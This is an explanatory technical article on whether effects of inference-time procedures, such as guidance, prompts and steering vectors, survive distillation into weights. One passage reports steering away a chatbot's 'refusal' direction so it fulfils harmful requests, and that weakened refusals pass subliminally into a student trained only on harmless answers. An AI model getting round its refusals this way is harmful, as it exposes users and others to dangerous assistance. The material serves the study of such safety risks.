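# Do behaviors achieved by inference-time procedures survive distillation into weights?

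## What does it mean to distill an inference-time procedure into weights?

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers first used it to shrink large models into small ones that cost less to run. They now also use it to train into a model's weights an improvement that otherwise requires an extra procedure every time the model runs. For example, a chatbot may be more polite when a long set of instructions precedes every conversation, or better at arithmetic when it answers each question thirty times and a checker picks the best attempt. Distillation trains a model to behave that way with no instructions and a single attempt. Whether the trained model does so, and what else the training changes, are empirical questions, and the answers differ between procedures. The answers also matter for plans to build safe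 AI that repeat this step many times, such as iterated distillation and amplification.

### Procedures that leave the weights alone

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and a program draws one answer according to those probabilities. The model works one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token's probability depends on the prompt and the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Researchers call a model seen this way a policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. The policy is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

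An inference-time procedure is anything added when a model runs that changes its outputs without changing its weights. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, survey a large family of them for language models, from rules for picking the next token up to programs that call a model many times. The procedures that matter here, a few of them from outside that survey, are these:

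- Guidance pushes an image generator towards its caption. At each step the generator makes one prediction with the caption "a red bicycle" and one without, and classifier-free guidance, the usual form, moves the picture away from the second prediction and towards the first. A number, the guidance scale, sets how hard it pushes.
- A prompt is text in front of the user's question, such as an instruction to act as a patient tutor and never give the answer outright.
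- A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Subtracting a "refusal" direction, for example, makes a chatbot comply with requests it would normally turn down.
- Best-of-N draws N answers and keeps the one that a reward model, a second model that grades answers, scores highest. A summarizer might write sixteen drafts and show the user one.
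- Search explores several continuations before committing to any, as a chess program does when it looks some moves ahead.
- Step-by-step reasoning spends tokens on working. Before giving 17 × 24, the model writes out 17 × 20 and 17 × 4.
- Privileged information is something the teacher sees and the student does not, such as the correct answer to the problem that the teacher is explaining.
- An ensemble averages the predictions of several models, for instance ten speech recognizers that started training from different random weights.

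### A map from one policy to another

The base policy, π₀(y | x), is the probability that the unaided model gives answer y to prompt x. A procedure F takes this policy and returns a different, ideally better one, π_F = F(π₀). Welleck and colleagues similarly define a generator as a function that takes a prompt, a model and some settings and returns a probability distribution over outputs.

Suppose a model gets a certain sum right 30% of the time. A procedure draws four answers, and a perfect checker keeps a correct one if there is one. All four are wrong with probability 0.7⁴, or about 0.24, so the model with this procedure is right about 76% of the time, even though its weights haven't changed. A student that has fully learned the procedure would be right about 76% of the time with a single draw.

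Distillation looks for that student. If π_θ is the policy of a student with weights θ, training adjusts θ to make this quantity as small as possible:

average over prompts x of D( π_F(· | x), π_θ(· | x) )

D is a measure of mismatch between two distributions. The teacher, π_F, is the model together with any procedure applied to it, and the student runs without the procedure. The student often starts as a copy of the teacher's model, so the procedure is initially the only difference between them.

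Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, describe training on best-of-N outputs as amortizing, because the developer does the heavy computation once, during training, instead of at every question. They also ask why a model that grades its own answers and trains on the winners should improve, since it receives no outside information. They propose that models are often better at checking answers than at producing them, and that training moves probability onto good answers that the model could already recognize but seldom gave. *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (2025) describes game-playing systems such as AlphaZero in similar terms, with search acting as an "improvement operator" and training putting its results back into the network.

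As Welleck and colleagues note, π_F usually can't be calculated for whole answers, but anyone who can run the procedure can sample from it. What the student can learn from therefore depends on the procedure. A prompted or steered model still gives a probability for every possible next token, all of which the student can match, while best-of-N gives only finished answers.

### Origins

The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), but the idea is older. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (Papamakarios, 2015) lists "compact approximations" from 2005 and "model compression" from 2006 as forerunners. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean used an ensemble as the teacher. The averaged predictions of ten speech-recognition networks classified 61.1% of short audio frames correctly, against 58.9% for a single network. One network that learned from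 the ensemble's probabilities reached 60.8%, more than 80% of the gain. Hinton and his coauthors also considered the probabilities of wrong answers important, because these show how the teacher generalizes. For example, it may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but a far larger one than of being a carrot.

Six years later, Askell and colleagues did the same with a prompt in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). The prompt consisted of fourteen invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, 4,600 words in all. They trained a model to make the same predictions without the prompt as it made with it, and called this context distillation. This differs from training on the prompt's text. A model with the list 1, 2, ..., 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next, while a model trained on the list learns about lists of that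 kind and would not be expected to start its output with 64. Context distillation did about as well as the prompt on many of their evaluations, though not all, and the contractors who talked with the models seemed to find the distilled one slightly worse.

### Whose text the student learns from

In off-policy distillation, the student trains on text or actions that the teacher produced. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes the usual material as complete teacher trajectories, including intermediate thinking. When the student later writes alone, each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next, so after a first mistake it is continuing a text that no teacher would have written and that its training never covered. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites an older result from imitation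 learning that, in the worst case, small imitation errors add up to a total that grows with the square of the length of the task.

In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher only scores it, token by token. Training reinforces tokens to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student did, and suppresses those to which it assigns a lower one. If the student makes a mistake in the second line of a proof, it is therefore trained on how to continue from that mistake. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) compared this approach with earlier distillation methods on small T5 models. The improvement over the starting student was 2.1 times as large on summarization, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic reasoning. The approach has since become standard. For example, according to *DeepSeek-V4*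 (2026), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trains separate experts for fields such as mathematics and coding, then merges them into a single model by on-policy distillation.

On-policy distillation, in which the student trains on answers it writes as it learns, is not always the better choice. In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) had the untrained student write its answers once and reused that fixed set throughout training. (Song and Zheng would count this as off-policy, because the text comes from an earlier version of the student.) The fixed set beat fresh answers for 14 of 17 teacher-student pairs. The difference depended on how much the teacher's and student's most likely next tokens overlapped at the start. For one pair with low overlap, fresh answers raised the student's average on competition mathematics from 9.0% to 26.2%, while the fixed set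 raised it to 39.8%. For a pair with 89% overlap, both methods ended at 74.1%. Zhao and colleagues favor the explanation that a badly matched student drifts into long, odd answers during training, and the teacher's scores mean little on text so unlike its own.

*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) reports that distilled students did clearly better than the original model when each had a few attempts at a problem, but the gap narrowed as the number of attempts rose towards 1,024, and the original eventually caught up. On-policy distillation seems to have helped the student reach, in fewer attempts, answers it could already produce. The experiment used a single small student model and mathematics problems, so the result may not hold elsewhere. If it does, on-policy distillation is poorly suited to procedures that lead the teacher to write things the student never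 would.

### Forward and reverse KL

The usual measure of mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL. For two distributions P and Q over the same answers it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over answers y of P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) )

It is zero when the two agree exactly and positive otherwise, and swapping P and Q changes the result. Forward KL puts the teacher first, so the teacher's probabilities weight the sum. Reverse KL puts the student first. Take a teacher that gives two answers equal probability and almost never gives a third, and two students that each get this wrong in a different way (the logarithms are natural ones):

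| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.002 | | |
| Student 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Student 2 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |

Forward KL is lower for student 1. Student 2 rarely gives answer B, which the teacher gives about half the time, and this adds 0.499 × log(0.499/0.01), about 1.95, to its forward KL. Reverse KL is lower for student 2, because student 1 gives answer C a hundred times as often as the teacher does, which adds 0.2 × log(0.2/0.002), about 0.92, to its reverse KL. In general, forward KL is large when the student rarely gives an answer that the teacher often gives, and reverse KL is large when the student often gives an answer that the teacher rarely gives. Student 1 is more worrying if answer C is a dangerous instruction, but if A and B are two legitimate opinions, student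 2 has nearly lost one of them.

Forward and reverse KL lead to the same result only if the student has enough capacity and training finds the exact optimum, which rarely happens with large language models (*Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, 2026). In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) argued for reverse KL because a small student trained to cover everything a large teacher might write ends up giving probability to text that the teacher would never produce. They preferred that the student cover less but do so correctly. However, when Agarwal and colleagues moved from forward to reverse KL, their students' outputs became less diverse.

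Reverse KL also doesn't directly penalize a student for missing an answer the teacher favors, as student 2 in the table shows. Answer B contributes 0.01 × log(0.01/0.499), or about −0.04, to student 2's reverse KL. Nearly all of the penalty comes from the excess probability on A, which adds about 0.66, while the small excess on C adds about 0.02. In *Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation for Language Models*, Peng, Lv and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in practice. Training gave little correction towards tokens that had high probability under the teacher but very low probability under the student. To address this, they add forward KL at the positions where the two models disagree most.

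Which model writes the text and which KL divergence to minimize are separate choices, and Agarwal and colleagues varied them independently. In practice, the two are usually linked. Ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's answers amounts to minimizing forward KL, while most on-policy distillation uses reverse KL.

### Five tests of survival

A low mismatch on the training prompts is weak evidence that a behavior has survived. A behavior can survive in at least five different senses, and a student can satisfy some of them but not others.

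1. Does the behavior appear on familiar inputs, meaning inputs like those in the distillation data?
2. Does it hold on new inputs? Hinton and colleagues removed every handwritten 3 from the data with which they distilled a digit classifier. The student still recognized 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, and 98.6% of them after the researchers corrected its built-in reluctance to answer "3".
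3. Can someone still adjust it? A developer can rewrite a prompt, lower a guidance scale or raise N from one day to the next. A student has normally absorbed one setting, and changing it may mean training again.
4. Does it withstand further training? Developers rarely stop at distillation, and later stages can wear a behavior away. An unwanted behavior can also prove stubborn. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, distilled students from teachers that differed in their willingness to accept harm to people, and later preference training made the students more careful without removing the difference between them.
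5. Has anything unwanted come with it? The students in that experiment had picked up their teachers' attitude to harm from correct answers to ordinary reasoning and knowledge questions.

### The transfer ratio

For the size of an effect it helps to have one number. The transfer ratio divides the change found in the student by the change that the procedure made in the teacher:

transfer ratio = (student of the modified teacher − student of the unmodified teacher) / (modified teacher − unmodified teacher)

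Each term is a score on the same test. A ratio of 0 means none of the change passed into the student, and 1 means all of it did. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) defined the ratio in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They used it to measure an unwanted change, but it works equally well for a wanted one. They weakened a chatbot's refusals with a steering vector, had it answer harmless questions, trained a student on the answers, and counted how many of 100 harmful requests each model fulfilled. Steering raised the teacher's count from 4 to 92. The student of the steered teacher fulfilled 60 and the student of the unsteered teacher fulfilled 6, so the ratio is (60 − 6)/(92 − 4), or 0.61.

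The experiment includes a control student because distillation changes a model regardless of what the teacher does. Here the control fulfilled two more requests than its teacher, and without the control those two would have been counted as an effect of the steering.

The ratio misleads when the procedure barely changed the teacher. At the weakest steering in the same experiment, the teacher went from 4 fulfilled requests to 5 and the student from 6 to 7, so the ratio was 1.00 even though each fulfilled only one more request. The ratio also varies with the strength of the procedure. It rose from 0.32 at the second-weakest steering to 0.61 at the strongest, so a ratio means little without the setting that produced it. And because it compares averages, a ratio of 0.5 can describe a student that shows half the change on every input or one that shows the full change on half of them.

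## What does an image model keep when guidance is distilled into it?

Most of the effect of guidance passes into the weights during distillation. Before distillation, a user can change the guidance scale for every picture. The scale stays adjustable afterwards if training covered a range of scales, but negative prompts, a common use of guidance, usually stop working. Distilled image models also tend to produce less varied pictures, though much of that loss seems to come from cutting the number of steps from dozens to a few, a separate change that developers often make at the same time.

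### How a diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. For each training example, a program adds a random amount of noise to a captioned photograph and gives the result to a neural network. The network predicts the noise, and training adjusts its weights to make the prediction more accurate. Some networks instead predict the clean picture, or the direction from one to the other, but a program can convert any of these predictions into the others.

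To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise. The network predicts what to remove, the program removes part of it, and the network makes a new prediction from the slightly cleaner result. This usually takes 20 to 100 steps. In many systems only the starting noise is random, so any difference between two pictures for the same caption comes from that noise.

### The guidance formula

At each step, classifier-free guidance combines the network's prompted prediction with its unprompted one, for which the caption is empty:

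guided prediction = unprompted + scale × (prompted − unprompted)

If the model predicts 0.6 for one number in the picture without the caption and 1.0 with it, the guided prediction at scale 3 is 0.6 + 3 × 0.4 = 1.8. At scale 1 it is 1.0, the same as the prediction with the caption, so only scales above 1 strengthen the caption's effect. Higher scales give pictures that fit the caption better but resemble each other more.

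Users can also replace the empty caption with a negative prompt, which describes what they don't want, such as "blurry" or "glasses". If the negative prompt changes the 0.6 to 0.9, the guided prediction becomes 0.9 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.2. A student trained only to output 1.8 can't respond to a new negative prompt or a new scale, because it takes neither as input.

### A student that takes the scale as an input

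In *On Distillation of Guided Diffusion Models*, Meng, Rombach and colleagues (2022) solved this problem for the guidance scale. They mainly wanted to make sampling faster, because guidance doubles the number of network evaluations. Their method has two stages, and the 2025 book *The Principles of Diffusion Models* still presents it that way.

In the first stage, the program picks a photograph, a noise level and a guidance scale at random. It runs the teacher twice on the noisy photograph and combines the two predictions at that scale. The student starts as a copy of the teacher's prompted network and learns to match the combined prediction in a single evaluation. It receives the scale as an extra input, much as it receives the noise level. Because the scale varies across examples, one student learns the whole range of scales.

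The second stage repeatedly halves the number of steps. In each round, a new student learns to do in one step what its teacher does in two, starting with the first student as the teacher. The new student then becomes the teacher for the next round.

Meng and colleagues' student still has no place for a negative prompt, since its training targets always used the empty caption.

### Guidance and step-cutting have separate costs

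Meng and colleagues tested several scales and step counts on small ImageNet pictures, so the two drawbacks can be told apart. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a large set of generated pictures with real ones. FID rises when pictures look wrong or lack variety, so lower is better. The scales follow the formula above, so scale 1 means no guidance.

| Scale | Teacher, 1,024 steps | Student, 16 steps | Student, 4 steps | Student, 1 step |
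|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.92 | 2.44 | 4.14 | 22.74 |
| 1.3 | 2.36 | 2.20 | 2.17 | 14.85 |
| 2 | 9.84 | 9.99 | 7.95 | 7.54 |
| 5 | 23.94 | 26.53 | 26.45 | 18.72 |

Even before distillation, increasing the guidance scale from 1.3 to 5 worsens the teacher's FID from 2.36 to 23.94. The 16-step student's FID stays close to the teacher's at every scale. The effect of cutting steps is clearest at scale 1, where there is no guidance and going from 16 steps to one worsens the student's FID from 2.44 to 22.74.

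The one-step student's better FID at scale 5 probably means that guidance affects it less. The inception score, which is high when a classifier easily recognizes what each picture shows, is consistent with this. Between scales 1 and 5, the teacher's score rises from 45 to 225. Dividing the student's rise by the teacher's, as in the transfer ratio, gives 0.84 with 16 steps and 0.73 with one. Here, the same student is scored at both scales. Making the student adjustable did little harm. At scale 5, a 16-step student trained for that scale alone reached an inception score of 217, against 204 for the adjustable one, but separate students for the three lower scales did slightly worse than the adjustable one.

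Training guidance into the weights need not even cost as much variety as applying it at run time. Tang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance*, kept the full number of steps and changed only the training target. To the true noise they added a multiple of the difference between the network's own prompted and unprompted predictions. They measured precision, roughly the share of generated pictures that look real, and recall, roughly the share of real pictures that the generator's range covers:

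| DiT-XL/2 image model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Guidance at run time | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Guidance trained into the weights | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The trained version has nearly all of guidance's gain in precision and almost none of its loss in recall. The training isn't strictly distillation, because the network learns partly from real photographs and has no separate guided teacher to imitate. That may be why it does better than guidance applied at run time, since a student that copied a guided teacher exactly would only match it.

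### Variety disappears in the first step

Most distilled image models in use run in a few steps, and they clearly produce less varied images than the models they were distilled from. Gandikota and Bau (2025), in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, generated 100 pictures for each of five prompts with Stable Diffusion XL and with a distilled version of it. They scored how much the pictures for each prompt differed from one another. The average score was 0.337 for the original model and 0.264 for the distilled one, and the score for "sunset beach" fell by almost a third.

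The student had nevertheless kept the concepts. Gandikota and Bau trained "sliders" on the original model, which are small additions to the weights that, for example, make a face older or a smile broader. They then attached the sliders, without further training, to four students made by different distillation methods. The age slider shifted pictures towards its target by 20% on the original model and by 18% to 27% on the students. The smile slider's effect varied more, from 14% to 34% on the students compared with 20% on the original. A developer can therefore reuse a slider after distillation but may have to adjust its strength. Sliders trained on a student also worked on the original, though the researchers had trouble training them on one of the four.

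If the concepts are still there, the student must be failing to use them. After each step, Gandikota and Bau calculated what the finished picture would be if the network's prediction stayed the same from then on. The students largely settled the layout in one step, while the original model needed about 30% of its steps. Gandikota and Bau then ran the original model for the first step and the student for the other three. Variety rose to 0.350, slightly above the original model's 0.337, and a picture still took only 0.64 seconds instead of 9.22. This worked best when the original model ran that first step with almost no guidance, so guidance may have been suppressing some of the recovered variety in the original model.

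Tang, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) confirmed the result on newer models in *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*. They distilled Stable Diffusion 3 Medium from 28 steps to four, and variety fell from 0.269 to 0.214 on their measure. When the teacher took over the part of the process that the student covers in its first step, variety rose to 0.312. Replacing later steps as well added little. The student's last three steps can evidently turn varied starting points into varied pictures, but its first step doesn't produce those starting points. The distillation method may contribute to this, because its ideal objective, reverse KL, doesn't directly penalize a student for pictures it never makes.

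Their repair, ReSeed, needs no teacher at run time. It adds a small set of constants to the network's activations during the first step, and training adjusts these until the step ends about where the teacher would have arrived from the same noise. The original weights stay fixed. For this model there are 72,192 constants, equal to 0.004% of the student's parameters, and they are the same for every prompt and every starting noise. Adding them raised variety to 0.294. Such a small correction is unlikely to have restored pictures the network had lost, which suggests that the student's weights had retained most of the variety. The repair closed 90% of the gap between teacher and student on the image model FLUX.1-dev, but only 56% on a video model, and some measures of picture quality fell slightly.

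The researchers also varied the guidance scale of the teacher that the repair imitates:

| Teacher's scale | Variety | Match to prompt (CLIP score) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.338 |
| 3 | 0.306 | 0.340 |
| 5 | 0.299 | 0.341 |
| 7 | 0.295 | 0.340 |
| 10 | 0.287 | 0.341 |

Raising the guidance scale from 1 to 10 reduces variety by 8% and improves the match to the prompt by less than 1%. The original distillation reduced variety by 20%. This comparison understates the effect of guidance, though, because the scale changed only the target for the first step, the student had already learned from a teacher at scale 7, and guidance in this model switches on only partway through the interval that step covers.

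ReSeed also lets the user adjust variety by scaling the constants. Multiplying them by 0.5 gives a variety of 0.255, and multiplying them by 1.5 gives 0.319 with a somewhat weaker match to the prompt. The guidance scale is a different control, but it has a similar tradeoff between variety and prompt match.

### Getting negative prompts back

A user could try to restore negative prompts by running the student twice, once with each prompt, and applying the guidance formula to the two predictions. *Normalized Attention Guidance* (Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) explains why this fails in models with few steps. A model with many steps changes the picture only slightly each time, so its two predictions stay similar and the difference between them is meaningful. After one of a student's large steps, the two predictions are already quite different pictures, and pushing one away from the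 other produces severe visual flaws.

Their method, which requires no training, makes the same push earlier, in the attention layers that combine the text with the picture. Each of these layers computes one output for the ordinary prompt and one for the negative prompt. The method moves the first away from the second, limits the size of the result, and then mixes it with the original output to keep it within a range the later layers can handle.

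Chen and colleagues tested seven models that lack ordinary guidance, and prompt match and measured picture quality improved in all of them. One of the seven, FLUX.1-dev, still takes 25 steps, so a model can lose the ability to use negative prompts without a drastic cut in steps. The measurements all used the negative prompt "Low resolution, blurry", so they are stronger evidence of better pictures than of control over what appears in them. The evidence for removing a particular thing, such as glasses or a tiger, consists of example pictures. The researchers also show failures, including a picture that stayed in color when the negative prompt was "Color photography".

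The repair is itself an inference-time procedure, and it undoes part of the speedup from distillation. It lengthens each step by 12% to 87%, depending on the model, whereas ordinary guidance would add 34% to 100%.

### Errors that cancel at one scale

Another way to keep both the scale and the negative prompt is to let the student go on making two predictions. Some recent on-policy distillation of image models does this, usually by training the student's guided prediction to match the teacher's. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Classifier-Free Guidance in On-Policy Diffusion Distillation*, found a weakness in this approach. Many pairs of predictions give the same guided result. Take the teacher from the earlier example, and a student whose two predictions are both wrong:

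| | Unprompted | Prompted | Guided, scale 3 | Guided, scale 1 | Guided, scale 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Student | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.8 |

If training uses scale 3, this student has no error left to correct. The mistakes appear only when someone changes the scale.

Whether this happens in practice depends on the teacher's inputs. In one experiment, the student learned to render text in images, and both models used the same empty caption for the unprompted prediction. Training reduced both errors together. At guidance scale 1, far from the training scale of 4.5, the student scored 73.9% for correct text and the teacher scored 75.2%.

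Problems arose when the teacher had information that the student lacked. In a video experiment, the teacher saw a person's pose in every frame and the student saw it in only four. The teacher used all the poses even for its unprompted prediction, so the student couldn't reproduce that prediction. In a similar experiment with reference pictures, Li and colleagues found that the student's prompted prediction improved during training while its unprompted prediction got worse. The video student, trained at scale 5, produced acceptable videos at that scale, with a Fréchet video distance (the counterpart of FID for video) of 67. The distance rose to 134 at scale 3 and 508 at scale 1.

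The remedy is to train the student on the prompted prediction and on the difference between the two predictions as separate targets, so that errors can no longer cancel. A student trained this way had a distance of 59 at scale 5 and 61 at scale 1. A test of whether a control has survived distillation therefore has to include settings other than the one used in training.

### An adjustable level in a language model

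Guidance also works on language models. The program computes next-token probabilities with and without an instruction, then interpolates or extrapolates from their logarithms. Suppose a model would choose "thou" over "you" 10% of the time without the instruction "Write like Shakespeare" and 50% of the time with it. Guidance at level 2 raises this to 90%, and level 0.5 gives 25%. As with pictures, each step requires running the model twice.

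Cideron and colleagues distilled this kind of guidance in *Diversity-Rewarded CFG Distillation* (2024), which, as its title indicates, adds a reward for diversity to counter the loss of variety. According to *DIAL* (2026), earlier work on models that generate token by token distilled guidance at only one level. *DIAL* follows Meng and colleagues in distilling a range of levels.

A language model has no natural input for such a number, so the researchers left its weights alone and trained an adapter, a small added network. The model receives only the user's request, while the adapter receives the instruction and the level. At one layer, the adapter computes a direction and a threshold for each token. If the model's activations fall below the threshold in that direction, the adapter raises them to it. Otherwise, it leaves them unchanged. Training is on-policy and requires no example answers.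 The steered model writes an answer at a random level between 0.5 and 2, and the adapter learns to match the probabilities that guidance would give at that level. The range stops at 2 because the guided teacher's text becomes less coherent beyond that.

The level can still be adjusted for instructions that the adapter never saw in training. On the model Gemma-2-9B, judges rated how strongly answers expressed a requested concept on a scale from 0 to 2. The rating rose smoothly from 0.20 at level 0.5 to 1.42 at level 2. The adapter also kept 96% to 99% of the model's normal output speed in the serving system vLLM, while ordinary guidance kept 41% to 86%. Distillation removes the second evaluation, but it does not move the instruction into the weights, since someone must still give it to the adapter.

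At level 1 the teacher is the model with the instruction in its prompt, so a perfect adapter would do as well as prompting. The trained adapter does worse, and how much worse depends on the kind of instruction. For personas such as "Be humorous", Gemma's rating is 12 out of 100 without the instruction, 92.5 with it in the prompt and 76.4 with the adapter, a transfer ratio of 0.80. For instructions that a program can check, such as "Respond in JSON", the model passes 9.6% of tests without the instruction, 72.8% with the prompt and 44.4% with the adapter, a ratio of 0.55. Raising the level to 2 brings the adapter only to 53.8%. One likely reason transfer is lower for these instructions is that an answer that is almost valid JSON fails the test, whereas a somewhat humorous answer can still raise the rating.

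## Do the effects of prompts and steering vectors remain once they are removed?

A prompt's effect usually outlasts the prompt if the student trained without seeing it. If the student saw the prompt throughout training, much of what it learned may depend on the prompt and disappear with it. Evidence on steering vectors is more limited but suggests the same pattern. Developers train without the prompt when they want a behavior to last without it, and with a prompt when the training data contain an unwanted behavior that they want to disappear once the prompt is removed. However, students trained without the prompt often do worse when given the original prompt again, and an unwanted behavior that seemed to have disappeared can return under a new prompt.

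### Where the prompt sits during training

| Arrangement | Prompt present when a model writes or scores the training text? | Prompt in the student's input during training? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context distillation | Yes | No | The behavior appears without the prompt |
| Prompted training | Yes | Yes | The behavior may need the prompt |
| Inoculation prompting | Usually not | Yes | The behavior mostly stays away without the prompt |

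Suppose a model replies in French 1% of the time, and 95% of the time when its prompt contains "Answer in French". The loss on a training example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it. Counting only the choice of language, the loss on a French answer is 4.6 without the instruction and 0.05 with it. Training on French answers without the instruction therefore makes a large correction to the model's default language, while training with the instruction hardly changes the default because there is almost no error to correct. Context distillation relies on the large correction and inoculation prompting on the small one. Prompted training also makes only the small correction, even if the developer wants the default to change.

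In *P²O*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly compared context distillation with prompted training. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The model can't learn from a problem it never solves, so the researchers searched for prompts that improved its attempts at problems it had solved at most once in six tries. When they trained the model on these attempts as replies to the problem without the prompt, it averaged 65.2% on six mathematics benchmarks. When they left the prompts in, it averaged 55.6%, below the 60.5% it reached through ordinary reinforcement learning without added prompts. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model trained with prompts had come to depend on them, and the benchmarks didn't include them. That model still beat the untrained model's 45.9%, perhaps because the easier training problems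 never had a prompt.

Removing the prompt creates another difficulty, because some of the text makes sense only with it, such as a reference to a hint that the student can't see. Lu and colleagues therefore skip tokens whose probability differs too much with and without the prompt. This raised the average score of a model with eight billion parameters by 2.4 to 3.4 points, but made almost no difference on average to a smaller one. They also found that the best prompt is not always the best one to distill. On one dataset, prompts from a stronger outside model worked better than the model's own while they were in place, but the model averaged 58.5% after training on the results, compared with 63.0% after training on the results of its own prompts.

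### Context distillation on familiar tasks

Askell and colleagues introduced context distillation in 2021 with a student that learned from fixed text. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (February 2026), Ye, Dong and colleagues instead used on-policy distillation with reverse KL and compared it with the older, off-policy method, which uses forward KL.

Some of their prompts were instructions for answering medical questions or recognizing hateful posts. Others were notes that a model had written for itself after working through earlier problems, such as a reminder that a number leaves the same remainder as the sum of its digits when divided by 9. The table gives accuracy, or the share of games won, in percent:

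| Task and model | No prompt | With prompt | Off-policy student | On-policy student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Hateful posts, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 77.6 | 78.5 | 79.7 |
| Sokoban puzzles, Qwen3-4B | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |

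The on-policy student did better in 10 of 11 such comparisons. The two methods differ in both who writes the text and the direction of the KL divergence, so the results don't show which difference matters.

Surprisingly, every student beat the prompted model it was imitating. Ye and colleagues point out that the students practiced on training questions that the prompted model had not seen. The choice of checkpoint may also have contributed. For mathematics and the games, the researchers saved a copy of the student every two steps and reported the one with the highest test accuracy, which favors both kinds of student over the prompted model.

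A later experiment by another group, reported in *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gives a less optimistic estimate. It used the same code and the same medical and hateful-post data, but averaged the last three saved copies. The prompt clearly helped three of the four models on both tasks. In these six cases, the student kept between 35% and 112% of the prompt's gain and beat the prompted model only once. These figures are not quite transfer ratios, because there was no control student. The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, gained less than a point from either prompt and was slightly worse after distillation than before.

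The teacher should also stay fixed. When Ye and colleagues updated the teacher along with the student, using one model for both, the share of Sokoban puzzles solved fell from 53.9% to 18.8%.

### Side effects on other tasks

Distilling a prompt for one task can damage a model's performance on others. Ye and colleagues tested how well their students still followed formatting instructions, which were unrelated to the distilled prompts. When they distilled notes about the game Frozen Lake, the off-policy student's score fell from 67.3% to 65.1%, while the on-policy student scored 67.1%. When they distilled notes on mathematics, neither student's score changed by more than a point. The difference was larger when they distilled the prompt for recognizing hateful posts into a small model and then asked it medical questions. The on-policy student roughly kept its original accuracy and scored about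 four points higher than the off-policy one.

These tests measure what else the training damaged, but not whether the prompted behavior carries over to new kinds of input. For instance, they don't test whether a student that has learned to spot hateful posts also spots hateful song lyrics.

### Giving the prompt back

If a student has fully absorbed a prompt, adding the prompt back should change nothing. To check this, Wang and colleagues distilled each prompt on-policy and then tested the student with and without it. Of their 14 configurations of model and task, eight used the medical and hateful-post prompts, four used hints for Sokoban and Frozen Lake, and two used general advice on solving mathematics problems.

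In 8 of the 14, accuracy fell when the prompt came back. In the rest, the prompt still helped, which suggests that the student had absorbed only part of it, or made little difference. Four of the configurations show the range (all figures are percentages):

| Student and task | Untrained model with prompt | Student without prompt | Student with prompt | Student with prompt, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
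| Llama-3.2-3B, medical questions | 73.2 | 74.8 | 65.3 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, Frozen Lake | 75.8 | 63.8 | 52.6 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Sokoban | 27.3 | 51.0 | 32.8 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake | 10.9 | 73.4 | 86.5 | 70.1 |

In the first two rows, the student with its prompt did much worse than the untrained model with the same prompt. Distillation had therefore damaged the model's ability to make good use of that prompt.

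Wang and colleagues also report "harm", the percentage of the student's correct answers that became wrong when the prompt was added. It reached 15.7% for Llama-3.2-3B on medical questions and 41.2% for Qwen3-4B on Frozen Lake. The medical figure is easier to interpret, because the model gave its single most likely answer each time. The games and the mathematics involved random sampling, so some successes would have turned into failures on a second try even without the prompt. For example, Qwen3-1.7B had 15.9% harm on mathematics, although its accuracy was almost the same with and without the prompt.

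The cause lies in what the training loss measures. With c for the prompt, the loss is

average over questions x of KL( student(· | x) ‖ teacher(· | x, c) )

The training loss includes the student's behavior only without the prompt, so training neither rewards nor penalizes changes in its behavior with the prompt, student(· | x, c). But the same weights produce both behaviors, so adjusting them to improve one also changes the other. The student could end up applying the prompt's effect twice, once from its weights and once from its input, though Wang and colleagues didn't establish this.

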